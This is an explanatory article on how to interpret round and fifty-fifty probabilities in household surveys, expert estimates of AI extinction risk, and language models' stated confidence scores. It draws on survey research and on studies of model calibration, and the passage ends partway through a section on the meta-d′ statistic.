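# How to read rounded and fifty-fifty probabilities in AI confidence scores and AI-risk surveys

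## What a stated probability of 50 or 90 percent can mean

A stated probability is a number, usually between 0 and 100, that someone gives for the chance that an event will happen or a claim is true. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked households for the percent chance of, for instance, living to 75 or losing a job within a year. AI researchers give probabilities that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce probabilities when someone asks how likely an answer is to be correct.

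Most of these numbers are round. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, and found few answers that were not multiples of five. Most of the exceptions were close to 0 or 100. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) found that 92 percent of the German households in its sample used only multiples of five when assigning probabilities to possible inflation rates. This piling up of answers on a few values is called heaping. For example, if 30 of 100 people say 50 and nobody says 49 or 51, the answers heap at 50. Language models' answers also heap, mostly near the top of the scale.

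Unless people hold only round-number beliefs, a belief of 49 percent should be about as common as one of 50. Heaping at round numbers is therefore a sign that many respondents report something other than the probability they have in mind. That probability, or range of probabilities, is the latent belief. For example, a woman who thinks her chance of living to 75 is 47 percent but answers "50" has a latent belief of 47 percent. In a face-value reading, researchers record her belief as exactly 50 percent. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, described this as the prevalent practice among researchers who analyze survey answers.

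Two examples from AI show what readers can miss when they take a stated probability at face value. In November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published a letter to his family. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* that Jurkovic compared the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 to a coin toss, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development. This event is broader than extinction, since people could survive but lose control of their future. In the second example, from *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 answer test questions and rate its confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). It gave 95 most often. Such a number is a verbalized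 confidence, the probability of being right that a language model states in its output when asked. For example, a model that answers "Canberra, 95" has a verbalized confidence of 95 percent.

### Ways to read a round number

In the simplest case, the number is exact. Someone who says 50 percent about a fair coin would reject 45 or 55. Jurkovic probably did not mean his number exactly, because he wrote that the probability was "similar to" that of a coin toss.

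A respondent may also round, and the number alone does not reveal how coarsely. A 50 from someone who rounds to the nearest five covers beliefs from 47.5 to 52.5 percent. From someone who rounds to the nearest ten it covers 45 to 55, and from someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 it covers 25 to 75. A 90 is less ambiguous because it cannot come from someone who rounds to multiples of 25 or 50. The coarsest common rounding that can produce it is to the nearest ten, which covers 85 to 95. A 95 also rules out rounding to tens, so it covers at most 92.5 to 97.5. Of these numbers, 50 therefore tells us the least about the respondent's belief, even assuming the respondent had one.

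Some respondents have only a range in mind, not a single number. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked 1,255 older Americans for their chance of developing dementia, then asked whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who said they had rounded could answer again with a number or a range. Of the people whose first answer was 50, 27.9 percent called it exact, 23.6 percent replaced it with another single number or confirmed it as their unrounded estimate, and 47.6 percent gave a range. Across the whole sample, the typical range was 20 points wide, and a sizeable share of the people who gave a range left out their own first answer. A modest interval drawn around a reported number may therefore not capture what the respondent believes.

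A reported 50 can also be a fifty-fifty answer, which means that the respondent doesn't know and carries no information about the latent belief. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed a surplus of 50s in surveys about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some people use the number for the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. Survey researchers disagree about how common this is. Giustinelli and her co-authors found that people who said 50 were barely more likely than the sample as a whole to give a range, which they count as evidence against the idea that 50 signals unusual ignorance. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents whether each number they gave was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents chose "don't know" more often for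 50 than for other numbers. Both results can hold, because a person who does not know the chances may still name a range of ordinary width when asked for one.

Jurkovic's coin toss could be a rounded 40 or 60, or an idiom for having no idea. The same letter gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, which suggests a real, if rough, estimate, since someone with no idea would have little reason to give the two dates different odds. Other statements are harder to interpret. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, spoke in a 2023 interview of "maybe" getting "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Recording this as 50 in a table of expert estimates would omit both "maybe" and "up to."

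People who don't know can also give numbers other than 50 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), when someone at an AI lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If that is right, a correction applied only to answers of 50 percent will miss some of the answers that mean "I don't know."

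A language model's stated probability can also be a habitual output, a number the model gives largely regardless of the question. Dai and Wang suspect that GPT-5.2's 95 is one, because only 85 percent of the answers given with that confidence were correct. The gap alone doesn't prove habit, since a model that really overestimated its own accuracy would show the same gap. But other evidence makes it hard to treat such numbers as exact beliefs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence for each of four mutually exclusive options, and the four numbers added up to more than 100 percent on average. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small models' confidences changed with the format of the request, so much that the results from two of the formats were slightly negatively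 correlated (−0.07). If both sets of numbers had reflected a stable underlying belief, they should have risen and fallen together.

The number that means "no idea" also differs between people and models. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 50 is the natural way to state ignorance, but it is right only 25 percent of the time on a four-option test question. Whether a guessing model should state 25 or 0 depends on the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompted models for a number based on "how likely your answer is to be correct", so a guessing model should state 25. Dai and Wang's scale starts at "no confidence", so a guessing model could reasonably state 0.

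### What the reading does to an average

Suppose that 1,000 researchers state a probability of human extinction from AI. Of these, 240 say 50 and the other 760 give answers that average 12 percent. At face value the mean is

(240 × 50 + 760 × 12) / 1,000 = 21.1 percent.

If all 240 are fifty-fifty answers, an analyst may drop them. The mean of the remaining answers is 12 percent, so the estimated risk falls by more than two fifths although nobody has changed an answer.

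Other readings of the same 240 answers give other figures, some between these two and some beyond them. The table keeps the remaining 760 answers at their average of 12 percent throughout.

| How the analyst reads the 240 fifties | Mean |
|---|---|
| Exact beliefs of 50% | 21.1% |
| Beliefs rounded to the nearest 10 (45% to 55%) | 19.9% to 22.3% |
| Beliefs rounded to the nearest 50 (25% to 75%) | 15.1% to 27.1% |
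| Half exact, half uninformative and dropped | 17.2% |
| All uninformative and dropped | 12.0% |
| All uninformative but kept, with beliefs anywhere from 0% to 100% | 9.1% to 33.1% |

Very coarse rounding and fifty-fifty answers cause most of the distortion, so an analyst most needs to know how common they are. Ordinary rounding to the nearest 10 percent hardly matters here.

The last two rows start from the same diagnosis but reach very different results. Dropping the 240 people and still calling 12 percent the group's average view assumes that they would also have averaged 12 percent if they had given a real estimate, but they may differ from the rest. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that respondents with less education and weaker number skills used 50 more often, and that their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for the link. AI researchers are more numerate, so the same pattern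 may not hold among them, but they could differ in some other way. For example, people who have never thought about the question might lean toward low numbers when pressed for an estimate.

Answers of 50 percent can distort a survey's mean more than its median. Suppose about 240 of 1,000 respondents answer 50 percent and the other 760 all answer lower. Dropping the fifties moves the median from about the 500th-lowest answer to about the 380th, so it changes only by the difference between those two answers. In expert surveys on AI risk, means run well above medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent on one extinction question.

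Three methods interpret reported probabilities more carefully than taking them at face value. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) proposed redistribution, which estimates how many more 50s there are than exact and rounded beliefs would produce, and moves the surplus to other values. Manski and Molinari developed the interval reading, which replaces each reported number with the range of beliefs that the respondent would have rounded to it. This method uses a person's answers to many questions to estimate how coarsely that person rounds. In *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, Kleinjans and van Soest (2010) fitted a mixture model. This kind of model treats each answer as the result of one of several response processes, such as rounding or giving a fifty-fifty answer, and estimates how common each process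 is.

### Data with outcomes and data without

Each of those methods depends on an assumption about what respondents meant. An analyst can avoid this problem when the truth later becomes known. An essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* contrasts the experts Philip Tetlock studied, whose confidence others should discount, with those Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied, who know how much they know. Analysts can tell the two kinds apart only by comparing explicit statements of confidence with what happened.

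The comparison measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A model is calibrated at 95 percent if 95 of every 100 answers it gives that probability are correct. For GPT-5.2, 85 of every 100 were correct. A developer who knows this can read each 95 as 85 without knowing why the model said 95. This correction holds for questions like those in the test, which in Dai and Wang's case covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On much harder questions, perhaps only 60 of every 100 answers given at 95 percent would be correct.

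The Brier score measures the gain. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 95 percent, a correct answer scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. If 85 of 100 such answers are correct, the average is 0.1375. If the developer replaces 95 percent with 85 percent, the average for the same answers drops to 0.1275.

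Well-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily useful. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of a list of yes-or-no questions, a respondent who says 50 percent to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are "yes". Their Brier score is 0.25.

Developers can usually check a model's confidence this way, because they can ask it thousands of questions to which they already know the answers. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because calibration needs many events and these estimates concern only one. Most also have no deadline, or one decades away. Even a 2030 deadline, like Jurkovic's, would help little. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. If humanity reaches 2030 safely without a slowdown, a forecaster who said 50 percent scores 0.25 and one who said 12 percent scores 0.0144. But that one case is weak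 evidence, because the safe outcome was only 1.76 times as likely on the second view as on the first (0.88 against 0.50).

For expert surveys of this kind, then, any reading of a stated probability remains an assumption, and researchers can test only whether the answers are consistent with each other. Grace and colleagues tested this with forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked half of their respondents how likely this was by given years, and the other half in which year it would reach given probabilities. The first group put the date for a 50 percent probability 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The form of the question therefore affects the answer a great deal, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate.

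## Why people answer with round numbers and with fifty

An analyst should tabulate round answers before deciding what they mean. Useful categories are 0 and 100; 50; 25 and 75; the other multiples of ten; the other multiples of five; and everything else. The numbers 25 and 75 need their own row because people who think in quarters use them but not 35 or 45. Fifty needs its own row because it may be a fifty-fifty answer from someone who might otherwise have said "don't know". For the same reason, the table should also include people who gave no number.

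Giustinelli and colleagues published counts of this kind for 53 questions from the Health and Retirement Study's 2002 to 2014 interviews. The table below compares two of these questions. One was about the percent chance that the stock market would be higher in a year (8,615 responses), and the other was about the percent chance of receiving an inheritance within ten years (51,559 responses).

| Answer | Stock market up | Receiving an inheritance |
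|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 9.0% | 75.5% |
| 50 | 33.5% | 4.3% |
| 25 or 75 | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Other multiples of ten | 38.7% | 11.5% |
| Other multiples of five | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Any other number | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| No number | 7.7% | 3.2% |

The same survey can thus produce a large heap in the middle of the scale or at its ends, depending on the question. Many answers at the ends may be quite accurate. For example, a man whose parents are dead and who has no rich relatives can be nearly sure that he will inherit nothing, while nobody can be that sure about the stock market.

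The share of 50s is a poor guide to how unusual they are. On the stock market question, 30, 40, 60 and 70 together account for 20.2 percent of responses, or about 5 percent each on average, and 50 is almost seven times as common as that. On the inheritance question, the same four numbers account for 2.4 percent, or 0.6 percent each on average, and 50 is again about seven times as common. So 50 stands out from nearby round numbers about equally on both questions. This ratio doesn't measure the surplus of 50s, however, because people who round to the nearest 25 or 50 also answer 50.

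The share of answers that are 50 also depends on who is asked. Interviewers in the Health and Retirement Study often skip a question because of what the respondent said earlier. When they asked about the chance of receiving $2,500 from other people within ten years, 2.1 percent of 30,644 responses were 50, compared with 24.3 percent of 3,270 responses for $10,000. The much smaller group asked about $10,000 may have had better reason to expect a gift, so the higher share probably doesn't mean that the larger sum confused people more.

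### Habits of rounding

About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. This makes sense if people care about ratios, since a 5 percent chance is five times a 1 percent chance, while a 55 percent chance is only slightly larger than a 51 percent chance. On every question, 25 and 75 together were more common than 35, 45, 55 and 65 together, which suggests some people round to quarters.

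Few people round very coarsely all the time. In the 2014 interviews, 4.8 percent of respondents used no numbers other than 0, 50 and 100. When Giustinelli and colleagues counted only the twelve questions that appeared in every round of interviews, the share rose to 12.7 percent, because the same respondents had fewer chances to give a finer answer. A survey with three or four questions will therefore make many people look like coarse rounders when they are not.

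Rounding is partly a personal habit. The researchers sorted people into seven categories by the most precise answer they gave, from no answers at all to numbers such as 37. Of those who took part in both 2002 and 2014, 39 percent were in the same category both times, and 78 percent were in the same or a neighboring one. Most people fall into two adjacent categories, so even if the two years had been unrelated, about 29 percent would have been in the same category and about 69 percent in the same or a neighboring one. The stability is therefore less remarkable than the researchers say. But a single stray 35 can move someone into the next category, so the real habit may be stronger than these figures show.

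### The phrase "fifty-fifty"

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin traced the excess of 50s, which habit does not explain, to open-ended questions, where respondents think of a number themselves and write it in a blank space. In two studies, the excess appeared with these questions and vanished when respondents chose from a scale that listed the possible answers. Since the scale also included 50, this suggests that the extra respondents did not really believe an unlikely event had a 50 percent chance.

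A respondent with no idea still has to choose something from a list, and an answer of 10 or 20 from that person may be as uninformative as the 50 it replaced. The heap at 50 can therefore disappear while the uninformative answers remain, spread over other values where an analyst can no longer identify them.

The wording of a question also affects how often people answer 50. In a large sample of adolescents and adults, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found fewer 50s when a question was about the percentage of a population than when it was about one individual. Someone who rounds only for convenience should do so with either wording, so this is good evidence that the phrase "fifty-fifty" is responsible for some of the 50s. People call a single event "fifty-fifty", but they would hardly use the phrase for the number of smokers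 in 100 who get lung cancer.

The same study linked answers of 50 to low education and weak number skills, and found more of them among children and for events that people felt less able to control. Human extinction from AI is a single event that most respondents can do little about, and both features attract 50s. The study covered ordinary respondents and everyday risks, so how far AI researchers' number skills offset this is unknown.

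Another experiment casts some doubt on the idea that the phrase is the full explanation. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned members of a nationally representative Dutch sample to one of three online formats. One group gave a number between 0 and 100, another marked a position on a line from 0 to 100, and the third used the same line with a magnifier that appeared after they clicked. All three groups judged their chances of dying, getting the flu and other health-related events.

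Both versions of the line produced fewer 50s than the open-ended question, especially among people with weak number skills. They also produced fewer 0s and 100s, which the phrase "fifty-fifty" can't explain, so the line seems to discourage round answers in general. People answering an open-ended question have to think of a number, and round ones come to mind first, whereas clicking on a line takes only a rough sense of position.

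Clicking on the line can also disguise a fifty-fifty answer. A person with no idea may click near the middle and land on 47 or 53, which looks like a careful estimate. Answers in all three formats correlated with health behavior and outcomes, and where the formats differed, answers from the line seemed to predict slightly better. This suggests that clicking did more than disguise 50s, since that alone should not have improved prediction. The improvement may come as much from finer answers near 0 and 100 as from the missing 50s.

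### Asking people whether they know

Changing the format shows how a group responds, but not what any one person meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), who linked 50 to "don't know", did ask individuals about the answers they gave on their chances of living or dying in the next ten years.

The study also tested whether the "don't know" answers contained less information. If people draw on what they know about their health, those who are older, have more diseases or see more specialists should, on average, give themselves a lower chance of survival. These correlations were weaker for the numbers that respondents had marked "don't know", so the follow-up question did identify less informative answers, not just modest respondents.

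Because the weaker correlations are not zero, an analyst who throws out every "don't know" answer may lose some information along with the noise. The follow-up offered only two choices, "good estimate" and "don't know". Someone who puts her chance of survival between 40 and 70 percent has some idea but not a good estimate, so she could reasonably mark either.

Researchers can also offer "don't know" from the start. Kiviniemi, Ellis and colleagues compared questions about health risks with and without that option in *‘Don’t know’ responding and estimates of perceived risk*, and concluded that leaving it out systematically biases people's estimates. Presumably, people who would have chosen "don't know" give a number instead, and their numbers differ on average from everyone else's.

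In the Health and Retirement Study, many people give no number when a question is hard. For example, 30.7 percent gave none when asked for the chance that mutual funds would rise 8 percent more than the cost of living over ten years. Saying 50 and giving no number may be partly interchangeable. When asked whether mutual funds would rise in value by the following year, 15.7 percent gave no number and 24.7 percent said 50, a total of 40.4 percent. When asked about the stock market instead, 7.7 percent gave no number and 33.5 percent said 50, a total of 41.2 percent. The similar totals could be a coincidence, since the stock market question appeared only in 2014 and the mutual fund question ran from 2002.

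Evidence on time horizons is harder to interpret. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes an Indian survey in which older people judged their chances of surviving for one, five and ten years. Answers heaped at 50 percent, which the paper links to uncertainty growing with the time horizon. But the chance of survival also falls over longer periods, so a 75-year-old who is confident about next year may sincerely put the ten-year chance near 50 percent. About one in four respondents gave themselves a higher chance of surviving a longer period than a shorter one. This is impossible, so it is better evidence that some answers were not real estimates.

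### Rounding for convenience or from doubt

Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to make an answer simpler or to convey that they know the probability only roughly. A man who believes that his chance of keeping his job is 62 percent may say 60 because it is easier. A colleague who thinks her chance is somewhere between 50 and 70 percent may also say 60. Rounding moved his answer two points from his actual belief, but she had no exact number in mind for an analyst to recover.

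Dovern and Glas asked people why they rounded. In July 2024, participants in a survey by Germany's central bank assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to several ranges of inflation over the next twelve months. Those who used at least one multiple of five then chose their main reason for rounding from a list of eight. The 2,174 answers were as follows.

| Main reason for rounding | Share |
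|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1% |
| To simplify the answer | 24.1% |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14.2% |
| To save time | 6.6% |
| Another reason | 4.1% |
| Not familiar with probability | 3.7% |
| Would rather not answer | 3.6% |
| Not familiar with inflation | 2.6% |

Even the people who rounded most coarsely seldom gave uncertainty as their reason. Among those who put 100 percent on one range or 50 percent on each of two, 16.2 percent chose that reason, compared with 13.3 percent of the others.

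Many of the two in five respondents who gave the most common reason had probably never thought about inflation in finer steps, so an answer such as 20 percent was as exact as their belief got. Their reason seems to support taking their numbers at face value, but it would be strange if their beliefs happened to fall on multiples of five so often. Dovern and Glas add that people may not know why they rounded, or may want to defend a number they have already given. The task also encouraged round numbers, because the percentages had to add up to 100. Someone who gives a single probability doesn't have that reason to round.

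The researchers also measured uncertainty without relying on people's explanations, by looking at how widely each household spread its percentages over the inflation ranges. Households that rounded more had wider spreads, after the researchers adjusted for the number of ranges used. Yet people who blamed uncertainty had almost the same spread as people who gave other reasons. The two groups differed by 0.02 percentage points of inflation, compared with an average spread (a standard deviation) of 1.64 points.

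One possible explanation is that the two measures concern different kinds of uncertainty. A person may be unsure what inflation will be but have a clear idea of the chances, like someone about to roll a die. Another may expect inflation of about 2 percent but not know how likely other outcomes are. The spread captures only the first kind of uncertainty, whereas "I was uncertain about my answer" could refer to either. The households with the widest spreads were those that said they did not understand probability, so some spreads may also reflect confusion.

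These results may not carry over to experts. Dovern and Glas note that professional economic forecasters who round report less uncertainty than those who don't. They cite the explanation that round forecasts come from personal judgment, and that forecasters who rely on judgment tend to be overconfident. In their own sample, better-educated people more often said that they had rounded to simplify or save time, and less often that they did not understand the concepts. If AI researchers resemble either group, a round number from one of them is weak evidence of doubt.

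There is better evidence that a lack of knowledge leads people to think in ranges. In the dementia survey described earlier, interviewers asked 578 of the respondents for their chance of buying long-term care insurance, and 42 percent had a range in mind. The interviewers then repeated the question, asking respondents to suppose they knew for certain whether they would develop dementia. The share with a range fell to 25 percent when respondents supposed they would not develop it and 17 percent when they supposed they would. Practice with the questions may explain part of the drop, but respondents became more precise about the same decision when given one hypothetical fact. Dovern and Glas also cite a laboratory experiment, unrelated to forecasts, in which uncertainty caused people to round more.

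### Reporting the most plausible value

The economists Lee Lillard and Robert Willis proposed a different explanation, which covers answers of 0 and 100 as well as 50. As Giustinelli and colleagues summarize it, a person considers many possible values for a probability, some more plausible than others, and reports whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most plausible value (the mode).

Suppose a woman's risk of a disease depends on a gene. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she lacks the gene, which would make her risk 5 percent, and a 40 percent chance that she has it, which would make her risk 65 percent. Her overall risk is

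0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 65 = 29 percent.

On this theory she says 0, because the most plausible single value is 5. If she rounded 29 to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, she would say 50. An analyst who takes that 0 literally would conclude that she feels perfectly safe.

If many people answer this way, answers of 0 and 100 need correction as much as answers of 50. But there are two reasons to doubt that many do. In the Health and Retirement Study, few people use only 0, 50 and 100, so the theory can apply to at most some of their answers. The dementia survey is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Of the 206 people who said their chance of dementia was 0, 73.3 percent called that number exact and 15.5 percent had a range in mind. Among people who answered neither 0 nor 50, 27.1 percent called their number exact and 53.9 percent had a range in mind.

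These figures don't rule the theory out. The woman in the example might call her 0 exact because she is thinking only of the more likely case. But the simplest interpretation is that most people who say 0 either mean it or have rounded down a very small number. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, tried to separate these groups by letting people give more precise answers between 0 and 1 percent when judging their risk from swine flu. The distinction matters most for disasters. Someone who rounds a 0.4 percent chance of human extinction down to 0 is off by less than half a percentage point, but leaves out a risk that many people would consider serious.

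### What the answers alone can show

Counting answers is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Suppose 34 of 100 people answer 50 percent. They might all have beliefs between 25 and 75 percent and round to the nearest 50. Or 10 of them might believe exactly 50 percent while the other 24 have no idea. The counts are the same in both cases, and surveying a million people would not help if the proportions stayed the same.

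Several answers from the same person are more informative than one. Someone who answers 3, 20, 50 and 85 to four questions can clearly use the scale, so her 50 is less likely to be a very coarse rounding than a 50 from someone who gives no other answer. The interval reading relies on this kind of comparison. But someone who is precise on one subject may know little about another. A doctor may have a careful estimate of her own chance of living to 75 and no idea what the stock market will do.

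Contradictions can reveal some empty answers. A person who gives a 50 percent chance that the stock market will rise by at least 20 percent in a year, and another 50 percent that it will fall by at least 20 percent, leaves no chance for anything in between, which hardly anyone believes. But consistent answers can be empty too. A person who knows nothing about the market can give 50 percent to both "the market will rise" and "the market will not rise" without contradiction.

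Experiments and follow-up questions add information that the original answers lack, but each has limits. People's explanations of their own answers may be wrong. A mixture model does not need those explanations, but it depends on assumptions about how each type of respondent behaves. Randomly assigning people to question formats avoids both problems but gives results only for groups. If 30 percent of people say 50 to an open-ended question and 12 percent choose it from a list, the format accounts for a net difference of 18 percentage points, but this does not show which of the people who said 50 would have chosen another number from the list.

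## Why language models state round confidence values

Researchers can ask a language model the same question on different scales and compare the results, because the model doesn't remember its answers from one separate request to the next, as a person would. Dai and Wang did this with 13 scales, including the usual one from 0 to 100.

Their questions came from three public test sets: 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects; 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K; and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table shows the six main models' stated confidence on the 0–100 scale and their accuracy, both averaged over the three sets.

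| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Right when giving it | Right overall | Share of top three values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
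| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Rounding explains little of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points, but confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model's most common confidence value is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. When Gemini gave a confidence of 100, its answer was only one percentage point more likely to be right than its average answer. For the other five models, the difference was three or four points.

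### Scales with unusual ends

If a model chooses a number because of its position on the scale, it should choose different numbers on a new scale. Dai and Wang changed only the scale's numbers and kept the labels at its two ends, no confidence and absolute certainty. The next table shows how often three of the models chose multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the whole numbers available on each scale shown.

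| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| 0–97 | 89.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| 0–73 | 76.8% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| 14–86 | 72.1% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| 7–79 | 74.5% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 3–38 | 58.3% | 65.2% | 68.4% |

On the stranger scales, the models' preference for multiples of five weakened, but they still chose them far more than one fifth of the time. On the 3–38 scale, between 8.6 percent (GPT-5.2) and 21.2 percent (Qwen3-30B) of answers fell outside the range by more than 1.75 points, or 5 percent of its width, as an answer of 40 would.

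The most telling result comes from the 0–97 scale, the one that changed least. The prompt defines 97 as absolute certainty, so a model that is certain should answer 97. Gemini gave 100 in 68.4 percent of cases on the ordinary scale. On the 0–97 scale, 93.8 percent of its answers were multiples of five, so at most 6.2 percent can have been 97. Most of the answers that had been 100 must therefore have moved to a number other than 97, probably 95. This is hard to explain unless the model is biased toward round numbers as such.

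The results are less clear for scales with a higher minimum. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers covered 7.2 percent of the range, compared with 12.4 percent when it ran from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang interpret this as a failure to spread out over the new range. But in points, the spread shrank from 12.4 to 2.9. A model that repeated its usual numbers regardless of the scale would still have a spread of about 12 points. GPT-5.2 moved its answers closer to the top, so habit alone doesn't explain this result.

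Unusual scales may also cause trouble because they require arithmetic. To express 70 percent on a scale from 0 to 73, a model has to calculate 51. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave four models problems with a calculable answer that required updating a starting probability on new evidence. Their average error was 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points larger on scales of 0–13 and 0–15 than on 0–100. Part of the damage that Dai and Wang found on odd scales may therefore come from conversion. Conversion can't explain the missing 97s, because models are told in the prompt that 97 means certainty.

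### Habits in the token probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, which Dai and Wang used for their main tests, the software always picks the most probable token.

The heaps are already present in the models' probabilities, although a temperature of 0 could create heaps by itself. Suppose a model gives 95 a probability of 30 percent and spreads the rest thinly over the other numbers from 85 to 99. At temperature 0 it writes 95 every time. At temperature 1 the software draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the model would write 95 only three times in ten. But when Dai and Wang raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on the MMLU questions, the share of multiples of five fell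 only from 94.2 to 88.1 percent for GPT-5.2, and from 88.7 to 81.4 percent for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

Dai and Wang also examined token probabilities directly in two models whose parameters are public. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4 percent of the probability on the likeliest tokens in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1 percent in Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, the figures were 67.3 and 69.8 percent. The probability on round numbers correlated with the share of round answers, with coefficients of 0.93 and 0.91. They consider this consistent with their hypothesis that models favor round numbers because such numbers are common in training text.

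The correlation only weakly supports that hypothesis, because a model picks each answer from those same probabilities. A model that puts more probability on round numbers will state them more often, whatever the reason for that higher probability. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to count how often different numbers appear in the training text, or train models on texts where those counts differ.

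How often a number appears in ordinary text is also unlikely to fully explain the pattern. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are almost certainly more common than 95, but models seldom state them as confidences. How often a number appears in similar contexts, such as "I'm 95 percent sure", might matter instead. If so, the models may have picked up the rounding habits of the people who wrote those texts. That still wouldn't explain why Qwen3-235B states 95 most often while Qwen3-30B, from the same family, states 100 most often.

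Results on arithmetic provide more direct evidence that training text affects how models handle numbers, although they are not about confidence. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites one study in which models reasoned more accurately about numbers that were common in their training text, and another in which accuracy depended on how the software split numbers into tokens.

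Some round numbers may come from the question. When Jhang stated the problems in percentages and used the 0–100 scale, 31 percent of responses included a number that also appeared in the problem. On the two small scales, 1 to 2 percent did. Jhang notes that a match doesn't prove copying. Errors were larger on the small scales, despite the fewer matches.

Models can also give numbers that aren't round when they have something to calculate. In another of Jhang's experiments, the correct answers were 43, 46 and 57 percent. When asked for a single number, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons step by step before it answers, was off by an average of 0.01 percentage points, so it was almost certainly not rounding to the nearest five. A model judging its own answer to a history question has no such calculation to do, so a round number may be a reasonable way to express a rough judgment, as it is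 for a person who thinks in ranges.

Evidence also suggests that stated confidence reflects more than habit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activity inside a model at the line break right after its answer. This activity explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained. Replacing the activity with its average disrupted the confidence reports. The model chose among verbal labels, so the result concerns how confident it claims to be, not why it might state 95 rather than 94.

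### The case for a 0–20 scale

Round confidences can still be useful if right answers get higher ones than wrong answers. Dai and Wang measured this with a statistic called meta-d′. They first converted every confidence to a number from 0 to 1 and chose a cut, such as 0.9. They then calculated the share of right answers above the cut (H) and the share of wrong answers above it (F):

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

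Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong answers are above the confidence cutoff, meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0, and high confidence does not make an answer more likely to be right.

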